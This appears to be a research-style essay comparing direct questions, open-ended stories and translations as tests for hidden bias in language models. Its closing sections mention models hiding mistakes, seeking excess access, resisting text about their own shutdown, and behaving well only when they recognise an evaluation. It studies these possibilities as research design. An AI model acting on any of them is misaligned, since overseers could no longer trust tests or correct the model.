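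Later studies repeated the test on somewhat newer models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked seven models directly, but in the word test the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), which covers medical topics, the average bias score was 0.38. GPT-4o showed more bias (0.45) than the very small and less capable Qwen3-0.6B (0.22).

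Indirect prompts don't always show more bias, though. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022, since updated with models from 2024) compared direct and indirect prompts on ten small open models. The direct prompts asked for the gender of someone with a particular job. The indirect prompts began an anecdote about meeting such a person, and the researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "he", "she" or "they". For jobs done mostly by men, the models gave the masculine 84% to 100% of the probability with direct prompts and 73% to 94% with indirect ones. For jobs done mostly by women, the two kinds of prompt gave similar figures.

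None of these tasks is a faithful transformation, but they support one reason for using transformations, which is that a model may show an association it doesn't state when asked. Like these tasks, a translation request doesn't mention the trait, but neither does a request for a story. Transformations therefore have this advantage over direct questions, but not over open-ended prompts in general. Post-training can also affect translations and paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini dropped slurs from its paraphrases without being told to, and DeepL often wrote "he or she" where the source left gender open.

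### A question and a story about the same role

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, by Sharif Kazemi and colleagues, compares direct questions with stories. The researchers first surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. They asked who in the respondent's country usually works in each of 12 occupations, such as engineer and hairdresser, and who usually does each of ten domestic activities, such as shopping for groceries. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

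They then tested eight models, five of them general (including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout) and three adapted to Indian or African languages. In the direct version of the test, the model answered the survey question in its own words. In the indirect version, it wrote something like a film script or a podcast about a person in the same role, and the prompt didn't mention gender. A male lead counted as −2, a female lead as +2, and a story with no single lead or no clear gender as 0.

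When asked directly, the models largely agreed with the people surveyed, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general models. In the stories, the correlation was about 0.23 lower on average across all eight models, and the scores moved towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). Under some assumptions about what "most often" means, these scores convert to an average of 44% male for the direct answers and 66% for the stories.

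The role of cook changed the most, from 16% male in the direct answers to 79% in the stories. (The Yoruba translation of this prompt confused "cook" with "police officer", an error that the researchers caught.)

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Someone who thinks that most doctors are men can answer a direct question with −1, but a story with a male doctor scores −2. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to the same three values as the stories, about three-quarters of the shift remained, though it was only marginally significant under the strictest statistical test.

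Temperature could also have made the shift look larger. The models wrote their stories at a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely words. If the lead's gender depended on a single word, a 60% preference for a man would produce a man in about 79% of stories. A low temperature can therefore magnify a slight male preference, but it can't explain why the preference seems to have switched from female to male for cooks.

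The shift also varied with the language of the prompt. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, it was small and not statistically significant when the prompts were in English. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no such increase in Hausa.

Grammar might explain some of the Hindi result. The Hindi prompt about a doctor uses masculine verb forms because its word for "person" is grammatically masculine, and a model may have taken this as a cue. But Yoruba has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so this explanation doesn't work there.

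Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models learned the pattern from film and television, where about three-quarters of characters are men. If so, the stories are better evidence of which gender the models associate with scripted characters than of which gender they associate with cooks. UlizaLlama3, the one model that moved towards women, is a Swahili model whose further training used conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, which fits the idea that training data matters.

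In this study, an open-ended prompt to write a script revealed a pattern that questions missed. This shows that what a model writes can differ from what it answers, but it gives no reason to think that a translation would have revealed the pattern better than the script did.

### What would the correct output have been?

Even a clear result from a story can be hard to judge. To see whether instructions would reduce the male shift, Kazemi and colleagues asked the models to include a balanced representation of genders. GPT-5.1's correlation with the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22 because it now overrepresented women. Whether this made the stories better depends on whether they should reflect what local people believe, who actually does the work, or an equal split. The researchers argue that this choice is a value judgement.

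A translation can usually be judged without choosing a baseline, because the source provides one for each output. This is the clearest advantage of transformations over open-ended prompts. If the source calls the doctor "she", translating the doctor as a man is wrong, regardless of what share of doctors are men. If the source doesn't name a country, "van Noord-Korea" ("of North Korea") is an addition, regardless of what newspapers usually write about missiles.

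Transformations have a smaller advantage over open-ended prompts when the insertion is obligatory, meaning that the target language requires information the source leaves out. When a Turkish sentence leaves an engineer's gender open, a single English translation with "he" isn't plainly wrong. The researcher has to count pronouns across many translations and decide what the count should be, which requires the same kind of outside standard as judging a story written from an open-ended prompt.

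Scoring is also easier when few outputs are possible. Chen and colleagues recommend asking models to predict a person's gender from a stereotype rather than the reverse, because only a few words express gender, while a stereotype can be phrased in many ways. "He was a soldier" and "He served in the military" mean much the same, yet a model may give them different probabilities. This problem is extreme for stories. Kazemi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read stories, and it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time when both had identified a gender. It was less reliable when it also had to decide whether a story had a single main character.

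A translation is easier to check than a story because we know roughly what each sentence should contain. But software still misses many added words, so an optional addition in a translation can be harder to find than a character's gender in a film script.

### Weak tendencies and missing traits

The source text provides a baseline, but it also hides much of the model's prior. Suppose a model has a 95% masculine prior for some job. If it wrote stories about that job, sampled at temperature 1, about 95% of the leads would be men. But if it translated a sentence with a feminine cue as strong as the voice in Conti and colleagues' example, where the likelihood ratio was about 560, the odds of a masculine translation would fall from 19:1 to 19:560, and the model would write the masculine only about 3% of the time.

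A good translator should behave like this, so a faithful translation is very weak evidence that the prior is absent. An error that contradicts a strong cue is more informative, though it may only show that the model used the cue poorly.

Studying rare insertions also takes far more outputs. Suppose a model writes a male lead in 70% of stories about one role and 50% of stories about another. A researcher would need about 90 stories for each role to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. In the earlier example, a model added content to 0.5% of sentences about missile programmes and 0.1% of those about space programmes. Detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 2,900 translations of each kind, even if the researcher found every insertion.

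Two methods can get around this problem. One is to study details that the target language requires the model to add. These appear in nearly every sentence, so translations into Italian can be as efficient as stories for studying gender. The other is to have the model rewrite a text repeatedly, which can make rare changes accumulate, although Perez and colleagues found that looser tasks pulled texts towards a common end point more strongly than rephrasing did. But these methods suit traits that affect single words or the tone of a text.

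Many of the traits that people most want to know about do not show up in a translation. A model might tend to hide its mistakes, seek more access to a computer system than a task requires, or favour one side of a moral dilemma, but translating a bus timetable gives it no occasion to do any of these. Translation also gives a model little to plan, because a plan needs several steps and a goal, and the only goal is to finish the translation.

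A researcher could, for example, ask a model to paraphrase an essay arguing that companies should switch off AI systems that disobey. If the model weakened the argument every time, but didn't weaken matched essays about old power stations, that would be useful evidence of how it handles text about being switched off. It might act quite differently if someone tried to switch it off. With an open-ended prompt, the researcher can at least ask the model for a plan or put it in a situation where it has to make one.

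Finding no sign of a preference when a model transforms a text is much weaker evidence that it has none than finding no sign in an open-ended task. The teacher model with a preference for dolphins wrote paraphrases that passed strict checks for faithfulness, but asking for its favourite animal would probably have revealed the preference at once.

### Rewording the prompt

Röttger and colleagues also tested whether small changes of wording alter survey answers. They replaced the opening question ("What is your opinion on the following proposition?") with nine near-equivalents and kept everything else the same, including an instruction to choose an answer. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so for 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its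 "view".

These changes moved the models further across the test's political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Yet both models stayed in the economically left-wing, socially libertarian quarter of the map under every wording. The direction of their lean was therefore fairly stable, even though their exact position was not. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing research in which models leaned the same way on various political questionnaires.

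The models' answers changed again when Röttger and colleagues let them respond freely. Open-ended answers are closer to normal use, but they aren't necessarily a truer record of a model's opinion. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people will use them and making claims only about that use.

Longer open-ended tasks may be less sensitive to wording than short ones. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tried ten versions of a short test prompt on the Llama 2 models, and ten versions of each of three longer writing tasks. The measured gender bias varied significantly more between versions of the short prompt. This may be because the opening request is only a small part of the text that influences each word in a long story.

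Results from transformations are only partly stable when the prompt or input changes. Models added far fewer explanatory notes to translations when the prompt asked for the target text only, and DeepL's choice between "he" and "he or she" depended on whether the sentence was part of a list. Asking three models to preserve an author's voice reduced their changes of style but didn't alter the direction. As with the political test, rewording seems to affect the size of an effect more than its direction. Ranking the two methods properly would require rewording a translation prompt and a story prompt to the same degree and measuring the same trait in both.

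### Predicting other behaviour

For most practical purposes, a test is useful if it predicts what a model will do in situations it didn't cover. Lum and colleagues examined this for gender and occupations by comparing a short test with longer writing tasks. The short test gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "accountant is", and measured the probability that the next word would be masculine or feminine. The longer tasks were writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, describing a fictional user of a product, and writing a simple text for people learning English.

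They calculated three measures of bias for 40 occupations. Neutrality is the average gap between masculine and feminine outputs in either direction, skew is the overall lean towards the masculine, and stereotype is how much more often the output matches the gender that dominates the job. For each measure, they ranked seven models on the short test and on each longer task. The table shows the correlations between the rankings:

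| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime story | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Fictional user | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Text for learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average rank correlation is 0.12, so choosing the model with the best score on the short test would be little better than choosing at random. But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

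The short test is also odd because it compares the probabilities of "his" and "her" after "Accountant is", where the model would rarely write either word.

The longer tasks didn't predict each other either, which is more worrying for open-ended prompts. Averaged over the three measures, the correlations were 0.04 between stories and fictional users, 0.06 between stories and texts for learners, and 0.18 between fictional users and texts for learners. If a bedtime story can't show which model will write the most balanced descriptions of users, there is little reason to expect a translation to show it, because translation differs more from the three longer tasks than they do from each other.

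Bai and colleagues found a closer connection between tests. They had GPT-4 do a word association task and then make a related decision, such as choosing which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7.

However, both tasks were in the same prompt. A model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" may continue the pattern, so the second answer isn't an independent test of the first. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. For example, it nearly always supported a female student who wanted to study science, but when it had to divide two subjects between a man and a woman, it tended to give science to the man.

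Even the ranking of traits by bias can change with the test. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (Liang and Mahmoud, 2025) tested GPT-4 in five languages and found that, of the traits tested, age had the lowest bias on a set of questions and the highest on word association. The study used only 100 questions per trait, and the two tests differ in content as well as format, so this is weak evidence that asking indirectly changed the ranking.

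Ladhak and colleagues' study of invented nationalities partly compares a transformation with a direct prompt. BART's direct completions matched the nationalities it inserted much more closely than Lum and colleagues' short test matched their longer tasks, perhaps because the completions and insertions both depended on the same association between a name and a country. But completing a sentence with a country is a much narrower task than writing a story.

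The results on gender are also loosely similar for translations and stories. GPT-5 favoured masculine forms when translating from Basque into Spanish, and GPT-5.1 favoured male leads in its scripts. The models, languages and sets of jobs differed, though, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

A fair comparison would use the same models for every task and a target that resembles neither method. A researcher could take Kazemi and colleagues' 22 roles and have each model do three things:

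1. Translate sentences about a person in each role from Turkish into English.
2. Write short stories in English about a person in each role.
3. Answer a direct question about who usually performs each role.

The target could be a decision, such as whether to give a job in that role to a man or an equally qualified woman. Before collecting the decisions, the researcher would use each of the three sets of results to predict which roles the model would give to men. The sampling temperature should be the same throughout, and the number of outputs should reflect what each method costs. If the translations predicted the decisions better than the stories did, that would be an argument for transformations, but only for studying gender, which translations from Turkish reveal in almost every sentence. To test optional insertions, the researcher would need another trait, such as a tendency to praise.

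### When a model recognises a test

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Since 2025, AI companies and outside evaluators have reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like an evaluation. A model that behaves well only on prompts that look like evaluations would pass many tests and still cause trouble in ordinary use.

Transformations might reveal more because a request to translate a hotel listing looks like ordinary work, while a questionnaire about political views or a story about an AI facing shutdown looks much more like a test. If a model adds praise to the hotel listing, the praise is probably not a reaction to being tested.

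But whether the task looks routine depends on the source text. WinoMT's sentences have been public since 2019 and all follow a few templates, so a recent model may well have been trained on them. Fifty sentences in a row about unnamed missile programmes would also look strange. To make the task look routine, a researcher has to hide the test sentence in an ordinary document, but the surrounding text might then explain what the model adds.

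Recognition also matters only if it changes what the model does. Bai and colleagues took many of their words from well-known psychology experiments that were probably described in GPT-4's training data, but it still gave stereotyped answers. Models that reason before answering may behave differently. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the word test and found that such reasoning reduced some of the bias. The models might have worked out what the test was for, or just considered each word more carefully. Reading their reasoning could help separate these explanations, if it reflects how they reached their answers.

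A researcher could place the same sentence for translation in a realistic document and in a list of obvious test sentences, with neighbouring sentences on the same neutral subjects in both. If the model added "van Noord-Korea" in the document but not in the list, it may have recognised the list as a test. The researcher could then add a line to the document saying that it is part of an evaluation, and see whether the model still adds the name.
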